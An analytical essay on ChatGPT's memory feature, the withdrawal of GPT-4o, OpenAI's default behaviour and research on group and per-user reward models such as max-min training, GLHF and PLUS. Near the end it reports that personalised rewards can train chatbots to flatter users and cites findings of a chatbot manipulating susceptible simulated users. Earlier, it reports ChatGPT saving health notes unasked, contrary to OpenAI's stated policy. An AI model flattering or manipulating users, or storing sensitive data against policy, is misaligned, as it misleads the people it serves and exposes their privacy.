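Unlike the other features, memory can work without the user doing anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT began to keep saved memories, short notes that it writes during one conversation and uses in later ones. A year later it also began to draw on old chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the system around that process, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. ChatGPT now condenses many conversations into a description of the user and updates it as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" in August. Users can read a summary and correct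 it.

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights, but with memory it plans around the wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners that the user mentioned in earlier chats. Memory could also solve the Pell Grant problem for a student who had once told ChatGPT that her family was short of money. OpenAI tests whether an answer uses the right facts and follows stated preferences, but those tests can't show whether users prefer the answers or are better off with them.

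*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT stores about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe and with at least 100 conversations each, donated their ChatGPT histories. The exported files record each time ChatGPT updates its memory, so the team could match every saved note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

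Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message with a recognisable request such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The paper lists only English search terms, but 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the team may have missed some requests. This probably matters little, because a larger study that covered several languages found a similar share. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had collected in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They looked for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and found that 95.4% of 7,051 notes had no request behind them.

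OpenAI's documentation does tell users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Dash and colleagues found a clearer conflict with another policy, under which ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. They had GPT‑4o check each note against the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It found personal data in 28% of notes, and data from the law's specially protected categories, mostly health, in 7%. About a third of the participants had notes about their health in memory. These percentages are rough, because GPT‑4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 notes.

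The same team had a language model rate how faithfully the notes reflect what users wrote. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that the model could not see. Other notes were guesses about taste. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but if the user was making a playlist for a friend, the note would be wrong in every later conversation about music. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, is less informative than these ratings. It is the average share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, and many words would appear there by chance.

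Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing health problems into lasting traits. In one of their examples, which they altered to protect the user, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They classified 41% of notes as containing health information, compared with 21% of conversations. However, most of the health notes recorded only someone's age, gender or occupation, and they scored more than half of the health notes as posing no privacy risk.

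Both studies cover saved memories, not the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. That system relies less on users' requests, so the share of memory that users ask for has probably fallen further.

The facts that would help a chatbot serve unusual users are often the ones that privacy rules protect. A grieving user who would like a reply that draws on her faith gets one automatically only if ChatGPT has stored her religion, which under OpenAI's policy it should do only if she asks. A student may not want her poverty on file either, though it is not a specially protected category. Simo wrote that some people turn memory off and delete every chat. They then get answers closer to the default.

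### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

Style settings adjust the current model but can't bring back an old one. When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It later said that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT‑4o's "conversational style and warmth".

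On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that most usage had shifted to GPT‑5.2 and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT‑4o each day. OpenAI did not specify whether this was a percentage of daily or weekly users. It had more than 900 million weekly users early that year, and 0.1% of them would be about 900,000 people. If half of the weekly users were active on a typical day, 0.1% of daily users would be about 450,000 people.

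The percentage also understates how popular GPT‑4o was among people who could use it, because free users had no access. If one user in twelve paid, as was roughly true later in 2026, about 1.2% of subscribers were choosing it. They had to select it themselves because ChatGPT offered GPT‑5.2 by default, and others may have preferred the old model without bothering to switch.

An average gives such a small group very little weight. If retiring GPT‑4o made everyone else slightly better off, for instance by freeing computing capacity and staff time, the average would fall only if each GPT‑4o user lost more than about 1,000 times what each other user gained.

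Many of these users saw themselves as a neglected minority. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* mentions a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o and concerns about accessibility. OpenAI answered that it had built what these users valued into GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, including the Friendly preset and the warmth control. That may be enough for someone who liked GPT‑4o's tone, but it would not give a novelist back the responses to her drafts that she had learned to expect.

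Some of these users may have wanted something a responsible company shouldn't supply. GPT‑4o was known for its people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Two months before the announcement, Simo had written that OpenAI must watch for people whose attachment to a model harms their relationships or well-being, though she called such cases extremely rare. One reader commented that this concern could turn into paternalism. The reader described ChatGPT as something like a friend and said it had strengthened her relationships with people.

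The evidence that safety drove the decision is weak. OpenAI's announcement gives usage and the new controls as its reasons and doesn't mention safety. The company had brought the model back in August, and it kept GPT‑4o available to outside software developers. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company that considered the model dangerous would probably have acted faster, although one worried mainly about lonely users might have made the same exceptions. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how many of the remaining users the model harmed and how many simply worked better with it.

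### The default for people who change nothing

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many users never change their settings, but the little evidence available suggests that most never do. The only public usage figure for a preset is for Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of responses. If all seven presets available in November 2025 had been as popular as Nerdy, more than 80% of responses would still have used the default style. Friendly may have been far more popular, so this is only a rough guide. Among Dash's 80 regular users, only 25 had ever asked ChatGPT to change its memory.

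For everyone else, OpenAI decides how ChatGPT behaves, apart from what memory adds. It sets out its intentions in the Model Spec, which it first published as a draft in May 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). It uses the document to guide training and evaluation, and invites public criticism of it. The document covers matters that users can't change through tone controls, such as how ChatGPT should handle political opinions, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

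OpenAI has asked the public about these defaults. It ran early pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a later survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and GPT‑4o wrote the fourth.

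The researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI noted that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so the 80% agreement may have had causes unrelated to the Model Spec. The average could also hide a group that mostly disagreed with the model. If the model had matched 90% of participants 85% of the time and the other 10% only 35% of the time, the overall figure would still have been 80%.

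The team looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views, using a researcher's reading of the responses and an automated search. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt, postpone or reject. They had some reason not to follow the rankings directly, because participants ranked the answers to each prompt by their own preference and may not have considered what would happen if a chatbot gave millions of people political arguments tailored to their views. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. Participants also had to be able to read English, which excludes many people who use ChatGPT in other languages.

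The survey also concentrated on preferences that participants shared. This is a sensible way to improve a single default, but it leaves out the disagreements that make having only one a problem. OpenAI acknowledged that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values. OpenAI would then have to decide which default each user gets.

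## Training reward models for groups and individuals

A company that wanted several defaults could write them itself, as OpenAI writes its presets, or learn them from users' judgements. It can learn only one default from a reward model that pools everyone's judgements. Researchers have proposed alternatives that range from modelling a few groups of users to modelling each person.

### Training for the worst-off group

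Chakraborty and colleagues, whose theorem concerns what a group loses under a pooled reward, suggest fitting a separate reward model to each group and then training one chatbot on all of them. At each step, the procedure finds the group whose reward model gives the current chatbot the lowest average score, and moves the chatbot towards answers that this group scores higher. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[\min_{u}\ \text{average of } r_u(x) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \text{drift}\Big],$$

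where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and $\pi$ is the chatbot. They call this the max-min method, after the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare.

A company usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, so Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by clustering. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the model that makes all of that user's recorded choices most probable, refit each model to its own users, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. If one model gives each of a user's five choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.4, the probability of all five is 0.33 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, so five choices linked to the same user are enough to place her. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, every user was in the right cluster after four rounds.

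That test was easy because GPT‑4 simulated the users and the groups had opposite preferences. Real people are harder to group. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, most people scored near the middle of both value scales, and clustering would assign each of them to whichever group was slightly closer. The company also has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

The results for the trained chatbots are weaker than they first appear. The table shows how often GPT‑4, judging for each group in turn, preferred the trained chatbot to the version before training.

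| Simulated groups | Max-min | Pooled, groups of equal size | Pooled, one group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school pupil / PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min clearly beats the pooled models trained on unequal numbers of users from the two groups. But max-min appears to have been trained on equal numbers, and compared with a pooled model that was too, it improves the worse-served group's results by only 1 to 5.5 points. With 50 test prompts, chance alone can easily produce differences of that size.

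The method also has a problem that more test prompts wouldn't fix. It compares scores between groups, so, like distortion, it depends on where each group's scale has its zero. In the admissions example, the gap is 0.9 for poorer students and 0.15 for well-off ones. If each group's less-liked answer counts as 0, the two groups do equally well when the chatbot mentions the grant one time in seven, so max-min training pushes it towards that rate. If each group's favourite answer counts as 0 instead, the target is six times in seven, even though the votes are the same.

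### Groups that overlap

Even when the comparison between groups is sound, focusing on the worst-off group does little for the others. Brodkey and colleagues point out that when a related method minimises the largest training error of any group, a group with a smaller error can still be far from the best result it could have had. Their own method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), compares each group's result with the best that group could have had and gives different people different answers. In their example with two types of user, knowing each user's type doubled average utility from 1/2 to 1.

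The company names the groups in advance and must know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. If the groups didn't overlap, it could run Nash learning inside each. But a woman of 65 who knows a lot about coffee belongs to three groups at once, and the chatbot can give her only one mix of answers. Treating every combination as its own group would avoid the conflict, but 20 groups have more than a million combinations, and most would have almost no data.

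GLHF keeps one mix of answers for each group, which Brodkey and colleagues call a specialist. Each user gets a weighted blend of the specialists for all their groups. If the specialist for older people gives the detailed answer 30% of the time, the one for experts gives it 90% of the time, and the two have equal weight, someone in both groups gets it 60% of the time. During training, each user compares one pair of answers. The specialists for all that user's groups then shift towards the winner and away from the loser, and a specialist gains weight if it would have done better than the blend. The final policy is the average of the blends from every round.

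Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed mix of answers would beat this policy by much when the members of any group compare them. The argument behind Nash learning's guarantee then applies to every group at once, so at $\beta = 5$ no group's distortion exceeds about 2.53, measured against the best single mix for that group. Adding groups requires little extra data, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Covering small groups requires much more, because the error for each group depends on how many comparisons come from its members.

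A bound of 2.53 is weak, but a second theorem gives a better one for groups whose members want similar things. Suppose members would average 0.90 if each received their own favourite answer, and 0.85 from the best single mix for the group. At $\beta = 5$ the theorem then guarantees them about 0.77, a distortion of 1.10. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, however, dividing users into groups doesn't improve the worst case.

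The theory covers only one prompt with a short list of possible answers, while a chatbot handles many prompts with open-ended answers. With four answers and six groups, guaranteeing that no rival mix of answers would win more than 55% of comparisons within a group takes roughly 190,000 comparisons from that group's members, all on the same prompt. A practical version would have to share what it learns across prompts, which the theorems don't cover.

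The experiments used far less data than the theory requires. In the coffee study, each method learned from about 3,000 simulated comparisons. With that many, the formula guarantees only that no rival mix would win more than about 92% of the time. GLHF still reduced worst-group distortion to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A version of GLHF that ignored groups reached 1.25, so most of the improvement came from using group information.

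Serving the four coffees at random, equally often and with no training, gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12. This was better than either method that learned one mix for everybody, because those methods raised average enjoyment across the population but lowered it for several groups. GLHF's advantage over random coffee is therefore small, and one version of it did slightly worse than random when the simulated votes were very noisy. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, for which a single mix is most likely to fail.

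A second study of chatbot answers used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of people. The model played 16 characters who rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. Serving the answers at random did much worse here (1.74), partly because two of the six were wrong.

### Models of the individual

The finest division gives each person their own scores. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only one addition:

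$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big),$$

where $z$ is some description of the user. This is a user-conditioned reward model. The methods differ mainly in what $z$ is and how they obtain it.

In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, $z$ is a list of numbers. A program called an encoder computes the list from pairs of answers that the user has already judged, and the reward model takes it as an extra input. The encoder produces a range of plausible lists instead of a single one because a few judgments leave much about a person uncertain. The numbers have no readable meaning, so users can't check what the model has inferred about them.

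Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler description. Their reward model, built at Google DeepMind, measures several features of each answer, and each person has one weight per feature:

$$r_h(x) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{h,2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x).$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in answer $x$, and $w_{h,i}$ is how much person $h$ likes that feature. Suppose one answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 1. Someone with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth scores the answers 2 and 1, and prefers the first. Someone with weights of −1 and 0.5 scores them −2 and 0, and prefers the second. In practice the model learns unnamed features from many people's votes. It then needs only a few dozen weights for each new person, which a standard statistical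 fit can estimate quickly.

They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and answers, with invented raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. Given ten votes from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. GPT‑4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten votes, did no better than chance. The choice of raters may explain this better than any weakness in the two models, because few people have a taste for adverbs and it is hard to guess from ten examples.

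In the same study, Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new person's votes. This predicted people's choices no better than the unchanged pooled model did. The pooled model had apparently never learned the features on which raters differed, because its training data did not link votes to the people who cast them. A company that discards the record of who cast each vote may therefore be unable to personalise its reward model later.

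### Describing users in words

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PLUS. A small language model reads a few of the user's past conversations and describes the user in ordinary language, in a summary of up to 50 or 100 words. The reward model reads this summary along with the prompt and the answer.

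The summariser and the reward model train in turns. The summariser gets a higher reward when its summary leads the reward model to give a higher probability to the answer the user chose, and the reward model then adjusts to the new summaries. In a dataset where half the users liked to discuss cats and half dogs, an untrained summariser wrote that one user preferred "short, factual information", which was true of the conversations but didn't help predict the next choice. The trained one wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats. Training mattered more than size on UltraFeedback users with two types of preference, where accuracy was 59% with summaries by GPT‑4o and 70% with summaries by a far smaller trained model.

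The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. In the last column, the model received a direct statement of the user's preferences or, for the people in PRISM, their survey answers.

| Users | Pooled | Variational preference learning | PLUS | Told the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, cats or dogs | 44.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated, birds or rabbits, after training on cats and dogs | 49.5% | 44.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
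| Simulated, two types (UltraFeedback) | 58.1% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Simulated, mixes of four qualities (UltraFeedback) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| Real people in PRISM, new conversation | 59.8% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Real people in PRISM, not seen in training | 62.9% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 62.3% |

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS achieves relative gains of 11% to 77% over the pooled model, although their figures for cats and dogs imply more than a doubling. All of these gains were measured on simulated users. For the UltraFeedback tests, the team also removed every pair on which all users agreed, leaving only the disputes that a pooled model can't resolve.

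Most of PLUS's advantage disappears with real people. PLUS beat the pooled model by three points when it was given five of a participant's conversations and had to predict their choices in the sixth. The test had about 1,000 choices, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. For 308 participants who were new to the models, the pooled model beat PLUS by about the same margin. The best result (65.3%) came from the distributional model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which represents disagreement but has no information about who the user is. Using participants' own survey answers didn't help either.

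### The 72% win rate

In the best-known result for PLUS, GPT‑4o's answers written with the user's summary beat its default answers in 72% of comparisons. With the newer GPT‑4.1, the figure was 69%. The prompts came from those 308 new PRISM participants, but the participants did not judge the answers. Another reward model did, after training on PRISM participants' choices and their survey answers about what they valued in a chatbot.

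This judge is weak because it is the same kind of model as the one in the table's last column, which correctly predicted new participants' real choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than a pooled model. It may also have rewarded answers for mentioning the participant's stated values. In one example, GPT‑4o wrote to a user that cats' autonomy "might specifically resonate with your appreciation for independence", which a person might well find odd.

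Part of the gain may not come from personalization. The published summaries are similar, and most describe a user who likes detailed, balanced or factual answers. Following those preferences could improve an answer for nearly anyone. Giving GPT‑4o a different participant's summary would show how much of the 72% depends on using the right person's.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Nam and colleagues used people's actual choices, asking GPT‑4o which of two answers a PRISM participant had preferred. Adding the summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1% for new participants, and from 52.2% to 73.0% for known participants in conversations about controversial subjects. GPT‑4.1 gained much less, and its accuracy for new participants was 74.4% with or without the summary. A stronger model may already infer from the prompt most of what a short summary contains. If so, the models of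 late 2026 would gain little from summaries like these, but the test would have to be repeated to find out.

### Data, newcomers and privacy

Barreto and colleagues find that about 30 votes are enough to fit a new person's weights well. That is little data for a statistical model, but users rarely rate answers. In the estimate from OpenAI's data, they rated roughly one answer in 750, so a typical user would need about 22,500 answers to produce 30 ratings. A product could instead ask newcomers to compare 30 pairs of answers at the start, but many would skip this, and those who completed it would not be typical users.

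PLUS largely avoids this problem because it can learn from ordinary conversations. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected answers, leaving the summariser only each user's questions and chosen answers, accuracy on the two-type users fell by only one point, to 68.3%. But the simulated users had chosen the answers in those conversations, whereas users in real chat logs usually just receive an answer.

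A theory by Barreto and colleagues may explain the poor results for new PRISM participants. They prove a bound on how far a reward model's performance in training can differ from its performance on the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, the bound never reaches zero, however many judgements each rater gives. If the total number of judgements is fixed, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different person. PRISM supplied about 1,000 people for training, while a large company could draw on millions, so the failure on newcomers may reflect a small dataset. But one judgement per person isn't enough to learn anyone's weights, so a company would need a broad sample to learn the features and several linked votes from each person it wanted to serve.

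Until those votes arrive, a new user could get the pooled scores. This is a fair reply to the objection about new users, but people who seldom react, whom the pooled scores already underrepresent, would wait longest for anything better.

Personalised scores also require a record of each person's tastes. Barreto and colleagues call this a small extra requirement because the training data only needs to identify raters by anonymous numbers. They add that each person's weights could be learned locally with little computing power. A phone could then hold the weights while the company held only the shared features. PLUS reveals more because it summarises a person in readable text, but users can read and correct that summary, which they can't do with a list of 512 numbers. Nam and colleagues say a company should strip sensitive information from conversations before training any of these models on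 them, but as with ChatGPT's memory, the sensitive facts are often the most useful.

### Who belongs in a group

Group methods need less data from each person but depend on the company choosing the right groups. Companies often know a user's country, language and age, and preferences differ on average between demographic groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

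But people within the same group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A reward model for women would still average over women who disagree with one another, and a woman with uncommon views would be no better off than under a pooled model. She might also object to getting different answers because of her sex.

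Brodkey and colleagues' theorems suggest grouping people by what they want. Custom instructions and past requests are more promising for this than age or ethnicity, and GLHF works with any group that the company can identify before training. Clustering can find such groups from the votes, but only if each person's votes are linked. A person's group could also depend on the subject, since the same person may want plain recipes and warm condolence letters.

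### Flattery and common standards

An exact model of what a user likes will include the user's weakness for flattery. Suppose someone compares 30 pairs of answers that differ only in whether the chatbot agrees with her, and she chooses the agreeing answer 22 times. A reward model fitted to her choices gives agreement a weight of $\ln(22/8)$, or about 1. If a frank answer scores 0.5 higher for correctness, the agreeing answer still scores about 0.5 higher overall, so training will push the chatbot towards agreeing with her. A reward model pooled across users would score the agreeing answer lower, because other people prefer frank answers.

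That protection was never strong. Williams and colleagues found that training on a single shared signal could lead a chatbot to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so, and Cheng and colleagues found that most kinds of people liked sycophancy. Personalised scores would make such targeting easier, since the model would no longer have to infer from the conversation who is susceptible. Letting people inspect their summaries would help only partly, because many of Cheng's participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective and would presumably see nothing to correct.

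A better remedy is to personalise only part of the score. Barreto and colleagues point out that a company can add hand-made features for things like safety and factual accuracy to the learned ones. It could then fix the weights on those features and let only the rest vary:

$$R_h(x) = w_1\, r_{\text{correct}}(x) + w_2\, r_{\text{safe}}(x) + \sum_i w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x).$$

If the company also limits how much the last term can change the score, no one's taste can raise a false answer's score above a true one's. With a limit of 0.4 in the example, the frank answer would win by 0.1. The company still has to find out what its learned features measure, because a feature that looks like warmth may include agreement.

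Matters of fact should be scored by the fixed part of the reward model, and length, format and tone by the personal part. Political questions are harder, because a user can want a chatbot to take her side without wanting it to say anything false. Barreto and colleagues argue that personalisation would let people with minority views participate more fully in public debate. But those people could also end up hearing their own views repeated by a chatbot they believe is neutral. No experiment described here tests which of these happens.

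The gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings shows that even safety isn't entirely a matter for experts. Ali and colleagues present their work as a preliminary step towards deciding how to balance expert and user judgements. In one of their experiments, training models on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on the majority's verdict for each answer. This suggests that a company can keep minority judgements without sacrificing safety. However, each answer had about three raters, so training on every rating also meant roughly three times as much data, which could explain part of the gain.

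The study can't show whether each group is better served by a model trained on its own ratings. Models trained on feedback from liberals, white participants and women scored 3.4 to 5 points higher than those trained on feedback from conservatives, Black participants and men, but GPT‑4o mini scored all of them by one standard. A conservative might have preferred the model that scored lower. Ali and colleagues checked the scores against human experts and found 85% agreement, so the standard for improvement was the experts' view.

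### Use in products

There is no clear public evidence that any company trains a widely used chatbot on rewards that differ by user. Barreto and colleagues, writing from Google DeepMind in 2025, described using a reward model that doesn't adapt to people as "today's prevailing practice". They were well placed to know, but they were describing the field in general, and their statement is now more than a year old.

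OpenAI's settings and memory work differently, because they change the model's input. But if a company trains its chatbot on conversations that contain stored memories, and gives those memories to the reward model too, the reward model can already score the same answer differently for different people. OpenAI's account of its reward signals doesn't make clear whether this happens.

Cost may be one reason companies hold back. A personal score has no effect until the chatbot uses it. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues generated up to 40 answers to each prompt and picked the one that the user's model scored highest. Generating even four answers per prompt would quadruple the cost of writing answers across all of ChatGPT's users. Putting a summary of the user in the prompt, as Nam and colleagues did with GPT‑4o, adds only a few dozen words, and ChatGPT's memory already does something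 similar.
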